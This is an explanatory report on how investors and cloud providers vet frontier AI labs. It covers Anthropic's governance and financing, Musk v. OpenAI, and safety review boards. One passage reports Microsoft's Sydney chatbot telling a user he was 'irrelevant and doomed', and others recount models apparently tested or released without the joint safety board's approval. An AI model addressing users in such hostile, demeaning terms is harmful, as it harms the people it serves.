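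The mission is also harder to enforce from outside. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim and not to benefit particular people. It therefore lacks the beneficiaries who could take an ordinary trust's trustees to court, so a reviewer has to check whether the trust agreement lets anyone else do so. In its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assessed its own progress against its charter and printed closing comments from the trust, which it plans to do every year. The reports may show investors what the company thinks its mission requires, but they are not independent assessments.

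### The founders' and employees' shares

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The Class A shares, which the public can buy, together carry the other 49.9%. Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' majority.

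The founders keep that majority however much of the company they own. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each of the seven held about 240 million Class A shares when Anthropic filed. Together, they held roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic and the same 50.1% of the vote.

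The founders can vote the share as a bloc only if most of them agree. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A holders, so the public would in effect decide. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for a period of 90 days. Anthropic told buyers in the S-1 that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders.

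Different groups therefore control the board and the general vote, and some decisions need the approval of both. Delaware companies generally change their charters by a board decision followed by a shareholder vote. The board, where the trust elects the majority, would have to propose any change to Anthropic's public purpose, and the founders could then vote it down. If all seven seats were full, the founders would need the support of at least one trust-elected director to start the process.

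Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares. These have no economic rights and carry votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. The shares matter because those protections appear to cover the trust itself.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, reported that a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could dismiss the trustees. They called this power a "kill switch". Its full terms were secret. They thought it made Anthropic a safer investment than OpenAI, whose investors have no such power, but also made the trustees more likely to give way to shareholders when profit and mission conflicted.

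By October, loops could find no such switch in the charter. Anthropic could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other share classes. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post on an earlier charter, had reached much the same reading and said it seemed crazy. loops inferred that the real mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

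Mowshowitz then concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees presumably do so through the limited vote on Class E shares. If so, the people who can overrule the trust may no longer be the ones Fried and Reiter had in mind. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, according to Zinner's account of the prospectus, but those shares are non-voting. A partner that had expected to help form a supermajority needs to check whether its shares still count towards one.

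The change may not make the trust any safer. The founders hold ordinary shares, and employees often receive them as part of their pay, so both groups could lose money if the trust's directors held back a product. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with its chief executive against its board. But the founders and many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, so they may be slower than outside investors to dismantle a trust meant to protect that mission.

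A reviewer should get the exact thresholds from the charter and the trust agreement, then work out who could meet them in practice. If a threshold is, say, 75% of employee votes, the founders may be able to reach it while they are popular but not after a dispute with staff.

### How far Microsoft looked into OpenAI's nonprofit status

Scott, a senior executive at Microsoft, saw a possible governance problem more than a year before the company first invested in OpenAI. In an internal email of 7 March 2018, he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors were "aware of these plans". He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort to concentrate machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for-profit thing on its back".

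Musk's lawyers cited the email as a sign that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. Scott told the court he had only been asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue the commercial plans it was pitching. The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who sits on Microsoft's board. Later that year, at dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit entity and joining the nonprofit's board.

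That was good evidence that one donor approved but poor evidence about the others, because Hoffman stood to gain from the new company and had ties to both sides of the deal. On cross-examination, Musk's lawyer also produced an earlier email in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, told Scott that OpenAI shared its work openly "per their basic tenet". Scott had testified that when he wrote his own email, he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source.

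The lawyer then asked whether Microsoft had checked specifically for compliance with nonprofit law. Scott said he didn't know, because others had handled the legal work. His answer is weak evidence of whether Microsoft checked, since a chief technology officer may never see the legal team's file.

Wetter testified that Microsoft's normal due diligence had turned up "no conditions related to Elon Musk". After winning the trial, Jay Jurata, one of Microsoft's lawyers, told The American Lawyer that the company "did extensive diligence that never located any conditions" on Musk's donations. "Extensive" could mean that Microsoft read every gift agreement and interviewed the donors, or that it asked OpenAI for a list.

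Even a perfect search for donors' conditions would not have been enough, because a charity has to use its assets for its charitable purposes whether or not donors attach any. A review of nonprofit law would have covered the larger questions of whether OpenAI could move its staff and technology into a company with investors, what the nonprofit should receive in return, and which regulators had to agree. These issues became obstacles in 2025, when the attorneys general, not a donor, prevented OpenAI from freeing the business from the nonprofit's control.

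Microsoft also maintained that it had relied on OpenAI's contractual assurances that the partnership would not violate anyone else's rights. Such assurances are standard and can entitle the investor to compensation if they prove false, but they do not show that anyone investigated. The lab may also be unable to pay that compensation when the investor most needs it. If a court had ordered OpenAI to pay a large part of the $134 billion that Musk sought from all the defendants, OpenAI might have had little left to compensate Microsoft.

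A reviewer worried that a donor attached conditions to a gift can ask the donor. Jurata emphasized that Musk had Nadella's personal number and, according to Nadella's testimony, never called to object at any of three major milestones. Musk's silence helped Microsoft in court, but a signed statement from him in 2019 that he had attached no conditions would have protected the company far better.

### The claim against Microsoft

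Musk alleged that Altman and OpenAI had obtained his donations for a nonprofit lab and then, with Microsoft's help, turned the lab into a business that enriched its leaders. He sued OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, alleging that it had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and Microsoft for aiding and abetting that breach.

According to Jurata, this claim required the jury to find that Microsoft actually knew of the breach and substantially assisted it, and that Musk had sued in time. Scott's email was relevant to whether Microsoft knew. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft's approval rights over major transactions gave it effective control over the conversion. Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any conditions and that it became involved only after Musk had left.

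*Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. Microsoft's lawyers had relied heavily on a 2020 post in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal.

Once the jurors had decided that Musk was late, they had no need to decide what Microsoft knew or what it had checked.

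Even a win on the merits would not have shown that Microsoft's diligence was good, because the claim required actual knowledge. A company that searched carefully and found nothing has a defence, but a company that barely looked may have one too, unless the court decides that it deliberately avoided the truth. The law of aiding and abetting therefore gives companies little incentive to investigate. An investor has better reasons to do so, since a successful claim against the lab could deprive the investor of the technology, the structure it negotiated and much of the value of its shares.

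The trial shows that a reviewer should answer an internal warning in writing. Scott's email was awkward for Microsoft eight years later partly because the public record contains his question but no written answer from a lawyer. A short memo in 2018 explaining what the lawyers checked, and why the worry did or did not matter, would have taken very little work.

### Do investors price the limits or expect them to give way?

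Investors in these labs may have understood the limits on profit and accounted for them in the price they paid. They may also have assumed the limits would be loosened once enough money was at stake.

Microsoft's treatment of the profit cap fits the first explanation, since Hood had clearly read the term and worked out what it might cost. No comparable estimate has emerged for the board's power to put the mission first, although that power could cost Microsoft more. A profit cap doesn't reduce a cloud provider's computing sales, but a decision to withhold a model could reduce both those sales and the value of the provider's stake in the lab.

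Stock-market investors often accept having little say. Technology companies that listed with several classes of share since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. The comparison is of limited use here because the strongest companies may be the ones best able to demand such terms, and because the founders who control them usually own a lot of stock, while Anthropic's trustees own none.

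The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's is a closer comparison. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board dominated by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades they settled disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced that the company's Israeli licensee would lose its licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

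It is hard to say how much of Unilever's loss came from this dispute, and Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in an arbitration related to this dispute or another in the paper. Three companies are far too few to estimate how often such arrangements fail. Still, the case shows that years without public conflict don't prove a limit has no force. An investor reviewing Ben & Jerry's in 2019 would have found nearly twenty such years.

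OpenAI's history gives more support to the second explanation. Investors successfully pressed OpenAI to remove its profit cap, which lasted about six years. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman, but pressure from investors and staff reversed the decision within days. Anyone who expected in 2019 that OpenAI's limits would weaken as it needed more money would have been largely right.

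Share prices are unlikely to settle whether investors expect a lab's board to stand by decisions that cost them money. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that the board will make a decision that would cut the company's value by 30%. The investor should pay 3% less for its shares if it expects the board to stand firm, and 1.5% less if it expects the board to back down half the time. That difference of 1.5 percentage points would be hard to detect among a day's price changes. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's shares traded near their $83 offer price and closed at $88.91. The discount might be easier to see in private deals, but Anthropic has redacted several of the prices at which its partners could convert their notes.

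Whether a limit survives pressure from investors probably depends on who will defend it. At OpenAI, the attorneys general let the profit cap go but insisted that the nonprofit keep control, which it did. An investor who expected every limit to give way would have been wrong about the most important one. An investor who expected OpenAI's board to defend that control alone would also have been wrong, since OpenAI had planned to give it up.

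Anthropic has no regulator in that position, so its limits depend more on the founders. Mowshowitz thought the S-1 played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and noted that Anthropic would pace its frontier development only if the whole industry did. Investors could reasonably read this as a sign that the mission will cost them little. But the founders don't need investors' approval to keep their voting majority, and they would keep it even after giving away most of their shares. If they accepted a large loss for the mission, Amazon and Google would have to rely on their contracts, because their shares would give them almost no way to object.

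## Checking safety practice, security and legal exposure

An investor whose shares carry no useful vote has to find out how the lab handles dangerous models before signing. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says a safety failure could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. Rolfes expects these risks to grow as AI agents gain autonomy and access to real systems. A cloud provider has more at stake than most investors because it also builds the lab's models into its own products.

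Cloud providers keep their checklists private, so the table below lists information that would answer each question, rather than what Amazon, Google or Microsoft asked for.

| What to check | Where the answer is | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and who can override it | Every version of the framework, and signed decisions for recent releases | A published policy, but no record of who approved the last release |
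| Evaluations of unreleased models | Full test reports, with dates and the exact version tested | Results for an earlier version, or a summary that lists only passes |
| Incidents | The internal log, with causes and fixes | "No material incidents", with no definition of "material" |
| Security of model weights | A list of the people and systems able to copy them, and reports from outside testers who tried to break in | A certificate that covers the office network but not the training cluster |
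| Training-data rights | An inventory showing how the lab obtained each dataset | A general claim that the data was "publicly available" |
| Lawsuits and investigations | Complaints, regulators' letters, lawyers' estimates of losses, insurance policies | A list of filed cases that leaves out threatened ones |

### The safety framework

A safety framework is a lab's written policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it must do before releasing a model that has them. Under the framework OpenAI published in late 2023, its leadership made the decisions and its board could reverse them, ETV Bharat reported. A new advisory group was to send its reports to both at once, so the board would not depend on the chief executive for bad news. OpenAI later created its Safety and Security Committee, which spent 90 days reviewing its safeguards and recommended independent governance of safety.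 A reviewer should ask which arrangement was in force at each past release and whether anyone used the power to reverse a decision.

Some frameworks let a lab relax its own rules in response to a competitor's conduct. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune (2025) that this meant "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

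An investor may welcome such a clause because it stops the lab from falling behind. But it makes the lab's safety depend on its least careful rival, so the investor should ask who decides that a rival's safeguards fall short, and on what evidence. Microsoft has a particular reason to ask because it has pledged money to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a careless release by one could loosen the rules at the other.

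Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, though many of the changes may have been minor. A contract that requires the lab to follow its policy "as amended from time to time" therefore gives an investor very little protection. A better contract would attach a dated version and require the lab to give notice before weakening the policy.

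### Test results and incidents

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (April 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Faster testing is not necessarily worse, since software can run many tests at once, but a lab has little time to fix problems if testers receive the final model three days before launch. An investor should therefore ask when testing began and ended, as well as for the results.

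Anthropic now publishes more about its models' risks than an investor could once have expected. It issues a system card with each model, describing some of the model's risks, and in 2026 it began publishing Risk Reports under its scaling policy. The first report assesses how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. The policy also has rules on what Anthropic may redact, how it selects outside reviewers and what access they get.

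An investor can ask for the unredacted report and the reviewers' comments. If the lab won't show them to an investor that is also a competitor, outside experts can read the documents and pass on only their conclusions, as is common in mergers between rivals.

An incident log contains only what staff chose to record, so a reviewer should also talk to former employees. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in Musk v. OpenAI that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work. Former employees may have grievances, and Campbell was a witness for Musk's side, but an investor can easily check what they say about which teams no longer exist.

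### Weights, training data and lawsuits

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, has the model. Labs keep their weights on cloud providers' servers, so Amazon would need to check its own security as part of vetting Anthropic. It can examine that security more thoroughly than any outsider, but its assessment would not be independent. Anthropic also uses three clouds, and a thief would need to break into only one that held a copy of the weights.

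How a lab obtained its training data can create more legal exposure than the training itself, so a reviewer who asks only whether the training was lawful can miss a large liability. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by authors. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies.

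An investor assessing a lawsuit needs a range of possible losses and some idea of the odds. It would have been badly wrong to treat Musk's full $134 billion claim as a likely cost, or to ignore it because OpenAI expected to win, since a loss could also have undone the company's structure.

### What investors do in practice

Most of the published evidence is about venture capital firms. *Risky Business* (2021), an Amnesty International study of 50 of the largest such firms and three start-up accelerators, found only one whose human rights checks might meet the United Nations' standards for business. Amnesty judged firms largely by what they disclosed or told it, so some may have done more than they revealed. The study is strong evidence that few investors had a formal process in 2021, but it does not show what investors do now or what cloud providers do.

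Investors have since gained several toolkits. In 2024 the World Economic Forum published a *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors*, and Australia's science agency, CSIRO, and the fund manager Alphinity released a framework based on interviews with 28 companies. Investors using the framework look first at how a company uses AI, then at how it governs that use, and then more closely at areas where the risks seem high. This suits a fund that owns shares in a bank or a retailer. An investor in a frontier lab also needs to know whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon and who could steal the model. Finding out requires specialists and access to the model.

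When Scott testified about Microsoft's diligence on OpenAI before the 2019 investment, he did not list safety as a separate item. Microsoft may have covered safety under another heading, and OpenAI's models were far less capable then. By 2023 Microsoft had detailed safety procedures, but the published ones cover releasing models and products, not deciding whether to invest.

### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

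The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 shows what a lab will disclose about safety when securities law requires it to warn investors. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems (failures to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals) as ordinary business matters. In the filing, Anthropic also warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems).

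Anthropic's own staff have given blunter warnings. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments and put the risk that AI could kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the risk from current models was low and that the danger lay in superintelligence. Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy.

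Both accounts can be accurate, because a prospectus is meant to cover losses to shareholders, and an estimate of the risk of human extinction is of little use for pricing a share. But Hubinger's colleague resigned over AI self-improvement, which Anthropic tells investors it needs to compete. An investor should ask what would make the company delay that work, who would decide, and how much revenue it would give up.

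The filing is more concrete about smaller problems, such as data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model. Mowshowitz mentions these issues among the reasons for a weak third quarter. A reviewer can check such issues against lost customers, but can't use sales figures to confirm or refute Hubinger's estimate.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Besides exchanging documents, Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. They set up its processes in 2021, two years after Microsoft's first investment.

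Microsoft described the board in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff prepared detailed records of how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including results from adversarial testing and, where appropriate, from outside evaluators. The board's review also covered the model's capabilities. By the time of the paper, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

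Microsoft then reviewed each product separately, since a filter or a limit on conversation length can change how safe a model is in use. Its Responsible AI Council settled difficult questions. Smith and Scott chaired the council, so they were best placed to stop a risky product. Both had also argued to Microsoft's board for investing in OpenAI, and that investment depended on such products. Senior executives often have overlapping roles like these.

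#### The release in India

In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled ones that American users got from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot three months later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later made the more serious allegation that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. According to a 2024 NZ Herald article, he had also noticed that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

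Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft denied the allegation at the time. The company had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. That could be true even if Microsoft switched to GPT-4 in 2022. The complaint on the forum shows that Sydney was in use but not which model it ran on, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

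Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a 2025 book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders. In this account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, published during the 2026 trial, treats the test as fact and lists it among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman. The test probably did take place without approval, but it is much less clear how many people used the model or who at Microsoft knew that the board had not approved the test.

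Hagey's book also describes Altman telling the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. The joint board may have rejected the other two or not reached them. The directors seem to have relied on Altman to tell them what it had decided, so they could be misled if he was wrong.

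#### Murati's testimony

In a video deposition played at the trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a different model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, identifies the board as OpenAI's own deployment safety board, while Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, calls it only an "internal safety board".

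Murati was almost certainly talking about the joint board. Microsoft used the same name for it in 2023, and so did the 2024 article that quoted Kokotajlo. OpenAI would have had little reason to run a second board with the same name and purpose. Reporters may have called it internal because the dispute was between two OpenAI executives.

Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. The lawyer then asked David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer said a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

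Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman misdescribed the lawyers' view, since she heard his statement herself, but it does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, passed the allegation on to the directors, but he had heard it from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The jury did not have to decide the matter.

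The two episodes exposed different weaknesses. In India, Microsoft apparently gave users access to a model without waiting for review by a board it had helped create. With GPT-4 Turbo, the board could review a model only if someone at OpenAI submitted it. A partner setting up a similar body should require the lab to notify it of every new model, including those the lab considers exempt. The lawyer who grants an exemption should sign it, and the body should report its decisions directly to the directors of both companies.

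### Could cloud providers enforce safety rules?

Some researchers want cloud providers to check on labs even if they haven't invested in them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that providers help governments regulate AI by securing models and hardware, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against those who break the rules. Much as banks screen their customers, a provider would establish who is renting a large amount of computing. It would also report training runs above a certain size and could refuse service to a developer that broke the law.

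The argument rests on how few companies can supply enough chips to train a frontier model. A regulator would find it easier to supervise a handful of cloud providers than every developer who might rent from them. Providers know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. This is usually enough to spot a very large training run without reading the customer's data, though not to tell whether the resulting model is dangerous. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. It would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic, which are American.

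Providers that own part of a lab have a financial reason not to refuse it service. If Microsoft refused to serve OpenAI for a month, it would lose about $3.3 billion in revenue at the late 2026 rate, unless it could quickly rent the capacity to someone else. If the refusal also cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft's stake would lose $13.5 billion, based on the stake's October 2025 valuation. Refusing a small start-up would cost Microsoft almost nothing, so providers left to their own judgement would probably be strictest with the customers that matter least to them financially.

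Owning a stake also gives a cloud provider some reason to prevent a disaster, because a catastrophe caused by OpenAI could wipe out Microsoft's investment. This incentive would help prevent accidents that mainly hurt the lab. It does less to prevent harm to the public, because a shareholder can lose no more than its shares are worth, however many other people suffer.

A better reply is that a regulator would decide what counts as a violation instead of the provider, and the provider would face a penalty for ignoring one. But the penalty would have to be very large to outweigh the cost of cutting off a lab. If Microsoft stood to lose about $17 billion by cutting off OpenAI and had a 50% chance of being caught if it did nothing, cutting OpenAI off would be cheaper only if the fine were above roughly $34 billion.

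A provider loses much less by reporting to a regulator than by refusing service, so reporting is the more realistic duty for a provider that owns part of a lab. The regulator could then decide whether to stop the lab and could order all the lab's providers to act together, which matters because a lab such as Anthropic could move work to two other clouds if one refused. In a 2023 paper, Microsoft supported a licensing system for highly capable models in which developers would share safety information with regulators. Under such a system a provider would not have to judge a company it partly owns, but the regulator would still need to check that the provider was reporting everything it saw, including its own use of the lab's models.

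## Structuring the money: instalments, notes and conditions

Even after the best review, an investor will still have doubts about a lab, but it can protect itself through the way it pays. It can hold money back until the lab passes some test, lend instead of buying shares, or provide computing instead of cash. Anthropic's backers have used all three methods, and OpenAI's have also made funding depend on changes to the company itself.

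### Cash at once or in instalments

A lab usually prefers to receive all the money at signing, because it can then order chips without depending on later payments. An investor that pays in instalments loses less if the lab does badly. It also keeps some influence after signing, which matters most to a partner whose shares carry no votes.

In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion provided immediately, according to Fortune (2026). The other $30 billion depends on milestones. Amazon agreed similar terms that month, with $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Microsoft and Nvidia had promised up to $15 billion between them in November 2025, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that "a portion" of it arrived in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. Anyone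 judging whether a lab can pay its bills should exclude, or at least heavily discount, money that has not arrived.

The parties also have to decide how to price the shares bought with later instalments. If they fix the price at signing and the investor may refuse to continue, the investor will pay when the shares have risen and refuse when they have fallen. If they set the price at each payment, the lab's existing owners benefit from any rise in between.

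Amazon's purchases in the second quarter of 2026 show how much the valuation can affect the stake an instalment buys. Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic's Series G preferred stock and another $5 billion into Series H, the first money it invested under the $20 billion facility. Series G had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, and Series H valued it at $965 billion. At those headline valuations, the Series G investment would buy about 1.3% of the company and the Series H investment about 0.5%.

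### Shares or convertible notes

Amazon exchanged some of its $8 billion in Anthropic notes for non-voting preferred stock in the first quarter of 2026, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

Notes suit a young lab that is hard to value, because the lab and its investors can tie the conversion price to a later funding round. But noteholders' claims as creditors may be worth little if a frontier lab fails. The lab rents most of its chips and its researchers can leave, so creditors might be left with only the models and some cash.

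Notes become costly for the lab if it succeeds. Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show a net loss of $23.3 billion, and Sacra, a research firm, attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of notes and similar instruments. The company's operating loss over the first nine months of the year was only about $1.3 billion. Mowshowitz dismisses the revaluation losses because the notes had in effect already converted. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's cash position, but other shareholders still give up part of the company when notes convert, and the conversion price determines how much.

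A partner that holds non-voting shares need not accept a much lower price when it sells them. Anthropic's Class N shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when the holder transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to the company's registration statement. Because the buyer gets voting shares, it has no reason to demand a discount.

Google's option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N shares carried no discount either, because its exercise price was the listing price. At $83 a share, the full amount would buy about 120 million shares. The option guaranteed Google an allocation in a listing that other investors also wanted to join, and it gave Anthropic a possible large buyer.

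### Cash or computing

A lab can spend cash on anything it needs, including salaries and chips from a rival provider, but it can spend computing credits only with the provider that issued them, so that spending always goes back to that provider. Credits can pay for the computing that safety tests use, but not for the people who design the tests.

Providers like credits because honouring them costs less than their face value. A provider that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales spends $700 million to honour $1 billion of credits. The lab should value the credits at what the same capacity would cost elsewhere, which may also be well below $1 billion.

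Cash can come with almost the same restriction if the lab signs a large spending commitment on the same day. A reviewer therefore has to read the investment agreement and the cloud contract together.

### Broadcom's $42 billion of notes

Broadcom works with other companies to design chips, including several generations of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which run AI models. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity. Broadcom agreed to finance up to $42 billion of that commitment, about a third, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

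Under an agreement effective from 31 March 2026, Anthropic can issue notes to cover the rent that a subsidiary owes Broadcom every quarter. Anthropic receives no cash from this loan, and the contract, which Rijo quotes, rules out paying any part of a note in cash. Broadcom supplies the chips now and is repaid later as a creditor or, if the notes convert, receives shares.

Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash as it falls due. Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter, so later interest accrues on earlier interest. The annual rate is 9% on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". At 9%, a $1 billion note grows by 2.25%, or $22.5 million, in its first quarter. In the second quarter it grows by 2.25% of $1.0225 billion, or about $23 million. After *n* quarters the debt is:

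$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)ⁿ

| Time since issue | Debt at 9% | Debt at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

The five-year maturity is illustrative and matches the length of the lease. The note purchase agreement, Exhibit 4.4 to the S-1, sets the notes' actual maturity date, which a reviewer should use in the formula.

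Anthropic would issue the notes over time, so interest would not accrue on the whole debt for the full period. If it issued $2.1 billion of notes at the end of each of 20 quarters, all at 9%, it would owe about $52 billion at the end, including roughly $10 billion of interest.

#### Is 9% expensive?

Other lenders have asked for about the same rate when they relied on Anthropic alone. In 2026 investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom backed $30 billion of this debt, according to Epoch AI. Semafor reported that the backed part would pay 4.75–5%, close to Broadcom's own borrowing cost, while lenders were discussing 8.75–9% for the rest.

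Broadcom's support therefore cut the interest rate by about four percentage points, saving $1.2 billion a year on $30 billion. The notes Broadcom itself holds cost more than their 9% rate suggests, because Broadcom can also convert them to benefit from a rise in Anthropic's value. But a lab short of cash may be willing to pay more for a loan that requires no quarterly payments.

#### What happens if Anthropic gets into trouble?

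Anthropic did not expect to sell any of the notes before its listing, and it had enough cash in reserve to pay rent as usual. The notes look more like insurance against a bad year than a source of money the company needed immediately.

The notes may give Anthropic little protection if it defaults. According to KSL, Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make a substantial part of the lease payable immediately and also limit its use of the notes to cover those payments. If Anthropic could still issue notes during a breach, it would pay the 13% rate. It also had to place cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026, and may have to add more. A reviewer should exclude that deposit when calculating how much cash Anthropic can freely spend.

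If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would at once lose a major customer, hold notes of doubtful value and face claims on the debt it had supported. Campbell and Pau, writing in The Information, described Broadcom's support for the Apollo deal as a risky way to boost demand for its chips, since it has less money to draw on than Nvidia, which has used similar financing.

Broadcom has nevertheless extended the approach. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will buy its chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom is supporting the chips' residual value, or what they are still worth later, for an amount equal to the debt that must be repaid first. The financing is part of Broadcom and Anthropic's wider capacity agreement, so a reviewer should check how much it overlaps with the $42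 billion of notes before adding them together.

Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing. Broadcom may also choose another company to provide the financing, which could give a lender Anthropic did not pick the right to become a shareholder.

### Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity milestones

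Google can make its $30 billion depend on how much revenue Anthropic earns. A revenue target gives investors an easy way to continue due diligence, because revenue shows whether customers want the product without anyone having to judge the research.

Anthropic has redacted the targets, but its revenue growth gives some idea of whether it might be meeting them. The Next Web put its annualised revenue at $30 billion in April 2026. In the third quarter, revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic would already have passed any revenue target set near the April level, although Google presumably asked for growth beyond that.

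Google can also affect whether Anthropic reaches the targets. It rents capacity to Anthropic and resells its models, and too little capacity or sales effort could reduce the revenue Anthropic needs to receive Google's money. Nothing suggests that Google has deliberately held back either, and doing so would hurt the value of its own stake. A lab negotiating such a term should still ask that periods when the investor delivered capacity late not count against the lab.

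Amazon's later instalments depend on computing capacity. The Next Web called the conditions "commercial milestones", which could mean sales targets, but Amazon's own accounts are more specific. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the facility becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing capacity, and it expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which would be around May 2029.

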